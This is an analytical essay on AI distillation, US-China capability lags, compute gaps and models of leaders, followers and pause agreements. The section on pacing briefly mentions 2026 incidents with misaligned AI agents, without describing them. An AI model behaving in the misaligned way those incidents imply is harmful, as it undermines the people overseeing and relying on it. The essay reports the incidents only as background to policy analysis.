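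Fedasiuk would impose sanctions only for large-scale fraud. He cites a Lawfare article arguing that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn outputs into training data. He also cites Lambert's essay *The Distillation Panic* to show that every AI laboratory uses the technique. Fedasiuk argues that if American companies could make their models impossible to distil, two or three of them would benefit and every other developer would lose out. In Interconnects, Lambert calls most distillation "rather benign". Developers often use a model to process and refine data they already have, using many tokens to produce a few good ones.

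The American positions share some ground, since NSTM-4 and IAPS both recognise a legitimate role for distillation. The disagreement is mainly about how much damage the government should accept to stop illegitimate distillation, which depends on how much the followers gain from it. Punishing the use of false accounts makes sense even if the gain is small, just as companies prosecute employees who steal things of little value. Blocking sanctions that disrupt American users of Chinese models are harder to justify unless distillation explains much of the followers' progress. Neither measure would do much to stop a follower from learning from outputs in a public dataset or from another Chinese company's open-weight model. Just Security concedes that controls on particular companies cannot easily reach this second stage of diffusion.

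The Fudan scholars reject the word "theft". They describe distillation as standard practice and point to Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna models. In their view, American companies want the government to protect huge investments from cheaper competitors. They mention the alleged fraudulent accounts but treat the dispute as one about the technique, so they leave Fedasiuk's argument largely unanswered. Although they oppose the American measures, they expect them to set back developers who rely on American outputs for a while, by raising the cost of the late stages of training and leaving a shortage of high-quality synthetic data. They then expect the measures to push developers towards more fundamental innovation.

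### Whether any measure has slowed a follower

The best evidence so far comes from anonymous sources in a Reuters report of 26 November. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One person attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Reuters concluded that the safeguards had slowed Chinese developers and, together with the chip rule, threatened their ability to build competitive models cheaply.

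Before the chip rule, Z.AI still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, so the safeguards and any other causes up to then had delayed it by two months at most. This fits the experiments on defences, which suggested that they would set a well-funded follower back by weeks or months. Developers also miss deadlines for ordinary reasons, particularly with a model four times as large as their last one, and they have an incentive to blame American restrictions rather than their own engineering. Z.AI has since released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If that is true, Z.AI has already made up for some of the delay through its own research.

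A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed its work too. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company switched teacher models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy, and that the latest releases from Google and Meta were attractive substitutes. Anthropic had warned about this displacement. As long as one good American model remains easy to query, restrictions by other developers mainly force a follower to spend time switching and to use the next-best teacher.

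The government's accusations have had no visible effect on Moonshot. Anthropic publicly attributed 3.4 million exchanges to the company in February and more than 23 million in September. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but Moonshot evidently did not stop after Anthropic, the State Department and the White House had all named it.

The chip rule may have a larger effect. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. If it loses that access completely, people familiar with the company expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, which would put the release of Kimi K4 around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.AI has begun running its own data centre on Chinese chips. Providers tightened their safeguards only months before the chip rule took effect, so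 the release dates of K4 and GLM-5.5 alone will not be enough to tell which restriction mattered more.

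## How far followers are behind

If restrictions on outputs or chips slow the followers down, their lag should grow. The latest measurements from several groups range from about three to seven months. Most groups compare open-weight models with closed ones, because outsiders can test both, but this only approximates the gap between followers and leaders. Chinese companies build the best open-weight models, but Amazon also publishes open weights and has plenty of chips, while Alibaba keeps some of its strong models closed.

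### Points and months

Researchers measure the gap either as the difference in scores on a given day or as the time since a leader's model first reached the follower's current score. Epoch AI does both with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which was 6.1 points below the 157.7 scored by GPT-5.4 Pro, the best closed model then available. The first closed model to score above 151.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was 153 days.

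A tiny change in a score can move the lag by months. Z.AI released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94, two weeks before Kimi K2.6. GPT-5 had scored 150.00 the previous August, which put GLM-5.1 243 days behind. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5, and its lag would have been 140 days, counted from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's margin of error for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1.

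To allow for such errors, Epoch AI recalculates all the scores many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples, and it averages the lag over every day in the period. From January to late May 2026, open models were behind by an average of four months and 8 points. The lag rises to six months if the open model's score must be higher than the closed model's. The six-month figure fits the 8-point gap better, because Epoch AI compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

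A lag also grows by a day every day until the follower's next release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Neither its score nor that of Claude Fable 5.1, the model it had matched, had changed.

The same gap in points can also represent a different number of months at different times. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. It rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and by about 2.2 a month between GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). An 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months at the first rate and less than four at the second. A follower's lag in months can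 therefore halve while its gap in points stays the same.

### The gap since 2023

Open models started far behind. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks, scaled so that the best result of each period was 100, and gave Meta's Llama-2-70B 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o, with 94.1 to 95.5. But OpenAI had already moved on to reasoning models, and on the ECI V3 was almost 10 points behind o1. Epoch AI's May 2026 scores give the following gaps on the release dates of six strong open-weight models:

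| Date | Open-weight model | Leading closed model | Gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | o1 (142.8) | 9.7 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, updated (142.2) | o3 (147.3) | 5.1 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (145.8) | Grok 4 (147.4) | 1.6 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.5) | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 7.0 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | 6.0 |
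| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 |

The gap of 1.6 points lasted 13 days, until GPT-5 widened it to 4.2.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, less than a month after V3. Raschka puts R1's lag at 130 days, which matches the time since OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. A chart by the programmer yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V3's lag at 9.8 months, the longest it records. The two series use different indices from Artificial Analysis, but they suggest that R1 cut the lag by more than half. Interconnects attributes this to DeepSeek switching to reasoning models quickly, before many American companies did.

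The gap also narrowed in human voting. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, open and closed models scored about the same for nearly a year after R1's release, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Closed models then pulled ahead with GPT-5.2 and, later, Claude Fable 5.

The lag looks fairly steady over the longer run. Epoch AI found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, compared with four for early 2026. Its earlier estimate of the gap in points, about 7, isn't comparable with the later 8, because in October 2025 it likened 7 points to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart in its May 2026 scores.

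Raschka counted Kimi K3 as 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July 2026, because it matched GPT-5.5 rather than Claude Fable 5. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that K3 had shortened the gap from a much-debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five, the closest open models had come since R1. Artificial Analysis's *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that the best open models trailed by 6 points on the company's main index in April. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by 1 September they trailed by 3 points on that index and by 5 on the ECI. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the same day, and by November GPT-6 Astra had raised the ECI record to 169 and Fable 5.2 had then raised it to 174.

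### The latest readings

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's findings on cybersecurity. Epoch AI keeps a separate cybersecurity index, which Barry uses for the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, also includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

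| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
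| AISI | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best open-weight models | About 7 months |

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. It did not give the gap in months, so the table's figures are calculated from release dates. They assume that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, as yaroslavvb's dates imply. In its full report, CAISI also calls GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

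In the British figures, the cybersecurity gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and has narrowed since. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). A follower that far behind still has a powerful model. In an Epoch AI experiment, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

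Mozilla's figure is based on the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lead of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). In Mozilla's fit, the length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, which would bring them level in less than a year. There is some reason to doubt this extrapolation, because neither the ECI nor Raschka's figures show open models catching up so steadily, and Mozilla campaigns for open software.

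### Why the readings differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the benchmarks used. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, by yaroslavvb's count, but about six months behind on CAISI's tests.

Tuning to benchmarks probably explains part of these differences. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for public benchmarks, and their models tend to do worse on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The furniture test also supports this explanation, since few developers would have had a reason to prepare for it. Well-known public benchmarks are therefore more likely to understate the lag than overstate it.

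Scores with an upper limit also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that on any such measure, a developer whose computing power grows more slowly eventually converges with one whose computing power grows faster, with both near 100%. If a leader scores 98% and a follower 96%, the gap is only 2 points, but the follower makes twice as many errors. The paper estimates that halving a model's errors takes roughly 90 times the training compute. On measures without a limit, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead or keep pulling away.

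None of these series includes leaders' private models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described GLM-5.3 as having a similarly strong ability to build complete cyberattacks. They work for Anthropic, which has an interest in stressing the danger of open Chinese models, but five months is still a short time after the announcement of a restricted model. Anthropic must have had the ability internally for longer than that.

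### Whether a follower has led

No follower has held first place on any of the broad indices above. On Chatbot Arena, open models keep catching up but "have not materially led", according to *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* (Tunguz, 2026).

Kimi K3 came closest. It placed third on Artificial Analysis's index and second on one from the firm Vals AI, but first only in Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on web interface code. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Beating OpenAI's best model on most of them is impressive, but Moonshot chose the benchmarks.

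Moonshot ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, which all have far more computing power. A follower can evidently overtake individual rich companies, but to lead outright it would have to beat whichever of them has done best lately, which is much harder.

### The compute gap

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The Chinese share leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

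Epoch AI also estimates the compute that went into training individual models. Its figures allow a comparison of models with similar ECI scores:

| Leader's model | Training operations | Follower's model | Training operations | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) | 33 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek-R1, updated (142.2) | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 3 months |
| Grok 4 (147.4) | 500 × 10²⁴ | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

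DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the training compute. Moonshot's ratio to Grok 4 is far more extreme, but Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative and thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently. These totals also exclude experiments, and both leaders and followers spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

An eightfold saving is at the upper end of what Epoch AI thinks distillation could contribute to broad ability. Much of that saving could instead come from better model design and from followers skipping experiments once someone else has found what works.

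### What a steady lag can show about distillation

The lag would stay at a few months if followers could advance only by copying leaders' new models, but also if nobody distilled anything and computing power grew at about the same rate on both sides. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that ECI-style scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so a leader that always had ten times as much compute would stay a constant number of points ahead. Epoch AI favours this compute explanation, though only as a weak guess. The gap in training compute has grown somewhat, and there is too little data on companies' total computing budgets to test the explanation.

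Ideas also spread without distillation. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. That is about as long as the longest lags in the table of readings. Competition could also narrow the gap. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers invest in several skills to win comparisons with one another. If returns diminish and developers can catch up quickly where they are weak, their overall performance converges. In data from Chatbot Arena, developers did improve most in the categories where they lagged.

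Comparing the lag across skills is a better test of whether followers rely mainly on distillation than looking at the overall lag. If they do, they should be furthest behind where leaders restrict access, such as in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's figures fit this prediction, showing a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and four in general ability. But CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, and the lag on furniture assembly is about seven months even though no leader restricts that. A follower may also pick up skills useful for hacking by training on a leader's ordinary programming work, which would hide the effect of the restrictions.

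Amazon, which keeps to the contract terms, makes the best American open-weight model, Ergo. It was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights were released, almost three times the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon has much more money and computing power than Moonshot, so computing power alone does not explain why Ergo was further behind. Distillation might explain it, but so might Moonshot's greater experience with open-weight models, and comparing two companies is not enough to tell.

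Providers have some of the most useful data, because they know which skills each network of accounts targeted and when they closed the accounts. MiniMax, for example, allegedly concentrated on coding by agents. If the answers it collected helped, its lag should have been shorter in that field than in others, and grown there after Anthropic cut it off. To check this, researchers would need dated lists of bans, private tests of each skill before and after the bans, and comparable results for developers that kept their access. They would also need each company's computing budget, including rented chips, to separate the effect of the bans from that of the November chip rule.

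## Models of a leader and a follower

A slowdown by the leaders would show how much followers depend on them. No leader has slowed down for long enough to test this, so the best available substitute is a model of how leaders and followers would behave.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute might keep up. It can invent better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or use the leader's models, mainly by training on their outputs (distillation). Epoch AI argues that copying and distillation mostly help a follower catch up, and that only faster invention could take it past the leader. To narrow the gap, any of the three also has to help followers more than leaders. For example, a new method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the leader with the same tenfold advantage.

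Epoch AI doubts that followers invent faster. A shortage of chips pushes them to use compute more efficiently and try unproven ideas, which is riskier for a leader whose training run is many times larger. But finding out whether an idea works at scale takes a lot of compute, and some inventions save more compute in larger runs. One example is the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Leaders also pay better. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

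Copying methods is easier than inventing them, but it still takes time. A follower that understood a new method perfectly on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods and weights.

Distillation from a stronger model is more one-sided in favor of followers, since a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI finds this route the most convincing, but doubts that it saves enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

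Catching up cheaply could help a developer overtake the leader, as Epoch AI accepts, because it leaves more money and chips for the developer's own inventions. Research costs are the main reason AI companies don't yet make a profit, so the saving could be large. But MiniMax and Z.AI still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the cost of research.

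### An equation for the gap

Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower. Each month the leader advances by a, and the follower advances by b through its own research. The follower also closes a share d of the gap by learning from the leader. The gap then changes at the rate

dG/dt = a − b − d × G

The last term covers distillation and every other kind of learning from the leader, such as reading its papers or hiring its staff. It is proportional to the gap because a follower that is far behind has more to learn. When the two are level, the term is zero, no matter how good the follower is at distilling.

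The gap stops changing when d × G equals a − b, so it settles at

G* = (a − b)/d

As an example with invented numbers, let one unit of capability be the leader's monthly progress at full speed, so that a = 1, and let b = 0.4 and d = 0.1. The gap settles at 0.6/0.1 = 6, which is a lag of six months. At that gap, the follower gains 0.4 units a month from its own research and 0.6 from the leader, so it advances as fast as the leader.

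Better distillation would raise d and narrow the gap, but once the gap settled again, the follower would still be moving at the leader's speed. To overtake a leader that keeps moving, the follower would need b to be greater than a.

From a starting gap G₀, the gap after t months is

G(t) = G* + (G₀ − G*) × e^(−dt)

If the leader stops, the follower at first advances at its old speed, then slows as there is less left to learn. It catches up after ln(1 + dG₀/b)/d months, which is ln(2.5)/0.1, or about nine, and then pulls ahead by only 0.4 a month. A follower with no research of its own (b = 0) would halve the gap every seven months but never close it.

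If the leader slows to half speed instead, the gap eventually settles at (0.5 − 0.4)/0.1 = 1, but it would still be about 2.5 after a year.

Restrictions on distillation would also change the gap slowly. Suppose they halved everything the follower learns from the leader, reducing d to 0.05. The gap would eventually double to 12, but after six months it would be only 7.6. The measured lags vary so much from one release to the next that very effective restrictions could be hard to detect in them for a year.

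The equation also gives a rough estimate of the effect of the freed resources that Epoch AI describes. If copying lets the follower triple the compute it uses for its own research, and research speed rises with the square root of compute (a plausible guess), then b rises from 0.4 to about 0.7 and the gap halves to 3. For b to exceed 1, the follower would need more than six times its original research compute. Savings from copying probably could not supply that much alone, but they could combine with a lucky discovery.

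### Followers with the same lag

Very different values of b and d produce the same lag. All four followers in this table settle six months behind a leader at full speed:

| Follower's own research (b) | Share of gap closed per month (d) | Share of progress learned from leader | If the leader stops | If the leader slows to half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 100% | Never draws level | Gap settles at 3 |
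| 0.2 | 0.133 | 80% | Level after 12 months | Gap settles at 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 60% | Level after 9 months | Gap settles at 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.017 | 10% | Level after 6 months | Follower overtakes after 13 months |

Measuring the lag does not show which of these followers a developer is, which is a problem for anyone who wants leaders to slow down. After a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents in 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for "pacing", which means running frontier research below its maximum speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) support pacing among American companies even if China does not agree to it. They therefore argue for asking how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, not how large it is today.

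To estimate it, they divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. They count distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers among the American sources. They prioritize distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and looks relatively easy to fix.

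This division does not quite match b and d. Smuggled chips come from American technology, but the follower uses them for its own research and would continue to if American developers stopped work. A forecast of the gap under a slowdown would therefore have to include them in b.

The dispute over Chinese progress is in effect about which row of the table is right. Anthropic says that a lack of compute holds Chinese developers back and that they have stayed close through gaps in export controls and large-scale distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's outputs are an efficient way to start a model off on reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing access to them would slow that progress much.

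If followers depend heavily on distillation, as Anthropic suggests, leaders can slow down without much risk that followers will pass them. If distillation matters little, restricting it is hardly worth the effort, but leaders who slow down are more likely to be passed.

### A more detailed model

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes the same kind of learning term in a fuller model. Capability in the model ranges from 0, when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1.

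Compute doubles every six months, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so compute growth alone doubles research speed every year. Better models also help with research, making it ten times as productive at the top of the scale as at the bottom. The follower benefits from both effects and also closes a fixed share of its gap with the leader each month until it catches up.

Gan based the estimate of how much followers learn from leaders on two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurement. The judgements are that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. These imply that the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month and that 81% of its progress initially comes from what Gan calls diffusion, meaning knowledge transfer of any kind. The simple equation gives almost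 the same answer, shown in the second row of the table. The result depends heavily on the two judgements. In Gan's constant-speed version, with the catch-up time still at 12 months, the share would be 58% for a lag of eight months and 94% for a lag of four months.

The 81% figure is probably too high. It implies that the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability, which is the speed that 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. Real followers have far more compute than that. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this may make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast, so the follower's own research would run at about 53% of the leader's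 speed.

Gan tested followers that do more of their own research but still lag by six months:

| Speed of follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Share of initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch a leader that stops |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 |
| 71% | 0% | 6.0 |

Parrack's follower would fall between the last two rows. By the square-root rule, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would work at about 32% of the leader's speed and would catch up in eight or nine months. Followers' record of efficient training makes it unlikely that they use their compute badly enough for the 13% figure to be right.

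Gan also uses the model to compare ways of slowing a follower that would otherwise catch up in 12 months. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Gan treats the cut in diffusion as better security for algorithms and the other two as restrictions on hardware. Distillation is only one part of diffusion, so stopping it might not halve the total and, on these numbers, would probably gain a leader less than three months.

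### If scarce electricity slows the leaders

Leaders might slow down without wanting to. If they could not get enough electricity for new data centres, their compute would stop growing. They would still have their existing chips, and their researchers would keep finding better methods, so *a* in the equation would fall but stay above zero.

Distillation would then narrow the lead, as in the half-speed example. Whether followers could go further would depend on their own compute. If the shortage held everyone back equally, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have a tenth, and b would probably stay below a. If the shortage affected only the leader while the follower's compute kept doubling every six months, the follower would have as much compute as the leader after about 20 months. It could then overtake the leader, and distillation would have helped mainly by keeping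 the gap small.

The leaders might also respond by keeping more of their compute for research and selling less to customers. That would raise a again and leave followers with fewer outputs to learn from. Epoch AI expects leaders to gain increasingly from running their best models on their own research, which would widen the gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. If this doubled the leader's speed to a = 2 and left b and d unchanged, the gap would grow from 6 to 16. The lag would grow only from six months to eight, because the leader would make the same progress in half the time.

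### If leaders agree to slow down

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times China's AI compute, an advantage of years, compared with a lead of only months in research. By this reasoning, American laboratories could match the speed of Chinese research with a fraction of their compute. They could also extend their lead by using twice as much compute for research as China does, and use the rest for safety and security.

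This works only if followers stop learning from the leader. At d = 0.1, if the leader only matched the follower's own research, its lead would shrink towards zero. With twice the follower's research compute, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast (a = 0.57 in the worked example), and its lead would fall from 6 to 1.7. To keep its whole lead, it would have to match the follower's total gains from research and learning. Parrack says that the American lead is illusory if China can distil or steal its way to it, and therefore wants to use the slowdown to improve security.

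Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less confident about acting alone. Lifland believes that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The project wants the United States to pause and negotiate with China. If China seems determined to race regardless, the project would have American developers continue as slowly as they can without losing, and try to slow China too.

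In the equation, a leader has to move at least as fast as b, the speed of the follower's own research, to never lose its lead. Stopping distillation makes a slower leader's lead shrink more gradually, which is valuable if the leader needs a few extra months, but it doesn't lower this minimum speed. Restrictions on chips lower the minimum because they reduce b.

Gan calculates this minimum for a leader that normally spends half its compute on research. If the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, the leader could cut that share to about 0.9% and stay ahead. If the follower's speed is instead 53%, Parrack's figure, Gan's formula gives about 14%. At either share, the leader would have plenty of compute for other uses but almost no time to react if anything went wrong, because the follower would be just behind.

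A leader could also slow its releases rather than its research. *America First*, a Substack essay, suggests that if other countries' models depend on the abilities of released American models, American laboratories might slow the public frontier together without giving up their lead. In the worked example, if a leader continued its research at full speed but held each model back for three months, and followers could learn only from released models, the followers would settle six months behind the released model and nine months behind the private one.

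The essay describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign release comes from what American models have made public. That is close to the share of progress learned from the leader. The worked example uses 60% for this share, but the real figure is unknown.

### Pauses that both sides accept

An agreement between countries would have to specify whether learning from the other side's models counts as progress. In Gan's version of a joint pause, both countries stop their own research and stop adopting anything that would improve their models, so the gap stays the same. If they instead stopped research but allowed distillation, then with d = 0.1 a gap of 6 would fall to 1.8 within a year, and the follower still could not overtake the leader.

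According to Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Letting China draw almost level might be attractive because it would meet part of that objection, but the United States would lose most of its lead.

Gan is more concerned with secret cheating. During a pause, neither side's models improve, so the visible gap between them stays the same, but the follower's compute keeps growing. The longer the follower waits before breaking the agreement, the less time there is to respond. It needs 12 months to reach the leader if it breaks the agreement at the start, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two.

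Whether an agreement survives depends on the cost of inspections. Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for keeping to the pause, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is also what a cheat gets if caught in time. If inspectors find cheating at a rate of m per month and have w months to do it, the cheat escapes with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

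which requires m × w to be at least 0.383. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperation compared with a race, and monitoring costs it 27m, so neither will pay for an m above about 0.056. For both conditions to hold, w must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause, and the agreement then becomes impossible to sustain in this model. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

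These dates come from invented values, so they aren't reliable predictions for a real treaty. How they change with the follower's dependence on the leader is more useful. A follower that gets 41% of its progress from diffusion, rather than 81%, catches up sooner, and the agreement lasts only 2.5 months. With no diffusion, the agreement cannot start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. So an independent follower is harder to make a deal with, at least when the deal relies on having time to catch it cheating.

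A follower that catches up can also still lose. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a three-year pause and overtakes the leader while the leader waits. After the pause, the leader restarts and reaches the top of the scale first, in month 40, because the follower has lost its source of easy progress and its own research is slow. A follower that did more of its own research would have a much better chance of staying ahead.

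### Gaps that close without copying

Some gaps would close even if followers learned nothing from leaders. This is the "meek models" argument, named after the biblical line that the meek shall inherit the earth. Fogelson and colleagues build on an earlier version from 2025, which compared a leader whose training spending grows exponentially with a follower whose spending never grows. Better chips and algorithms still raise the follower's effective compute every year, though more slowly than the leader's.

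The part of a model's loss that training can remove falls as a power of effective compute, so the gap in loss between the two is

A × C_F^(−α) − A × C_L^(−α)

where C_F and C_L are the follower's and the leader's effective compute, and A and α are positive constants. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually shrink too.

The gap in loss between the leader and the follower can take a long time to close. Suppose the two start level, better chips and algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by four each year, and the leader also triples its spending each year. If halving the loss takes 90 times as much compute, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate, the gap widens for about three and a half years, to 21% of the starting loss. After ten years it is still about 10%, and by then the leader is spending 59,000 times as much as the follower.

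Fogelson and colleagues also prove that if a measure has no limit and grows smoothly enough, the gap can close only if the measure rises extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log C), where C is effective compute. Whether an ability has a limit can depend on the user. A programmer who wants an AI agent to make fewer mistakes in a fixed amount of work can get no better than zero mistakes, while one who wants to hand over ever longer tasks can always benefit from a better model.

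None of this involves copying, so stopping distillation would not keep an ability scarce forever if people need only a fixed level of it.

### Who pays for the frontier

Large investors can still be the first to reach new capabilities as costs fall and older capabilities spread. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of efficiency gains. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level for the same money.

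Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and efficiency triples every year. After about two years, a developer with $10 million can train an equally good model. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million can train a model that would originally have cost $1 billion.

Distillation from a leader's model is an efficiency gain with a large access effect but hardly any performance effect at the frontier. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a stronger teacher as turning part of an expensive discovery process into a cheaper learning problem. Sequoia thinks distillation mainly shortens the costly final stage of getting from a strong base model to the frontier.

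A company may have less reason to pay for new discoveries if another company can sell the results. Suppose a leader spends $8 billion on a new model and replaces it after a year. The leader takes in $1.5 billion a month until a follower matches the model, and $0.5 billion a month afterwards. If the follower takes six months, the leader's revenue is $12 billion and its profit is $4 billion. If the follower takes three months, the profit falls to $1 billion, and at less than two months the leader loses money.

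Leaders have so far shown little sign of giving up. Epoch AI describes American data centre construction as larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Leaders also compete with one another, and one that cut its research to stop followers from free-riding would first lose customers to another leader. Followers benefit leaders too, for example by publishing methods that leaders can use at a larger scale.

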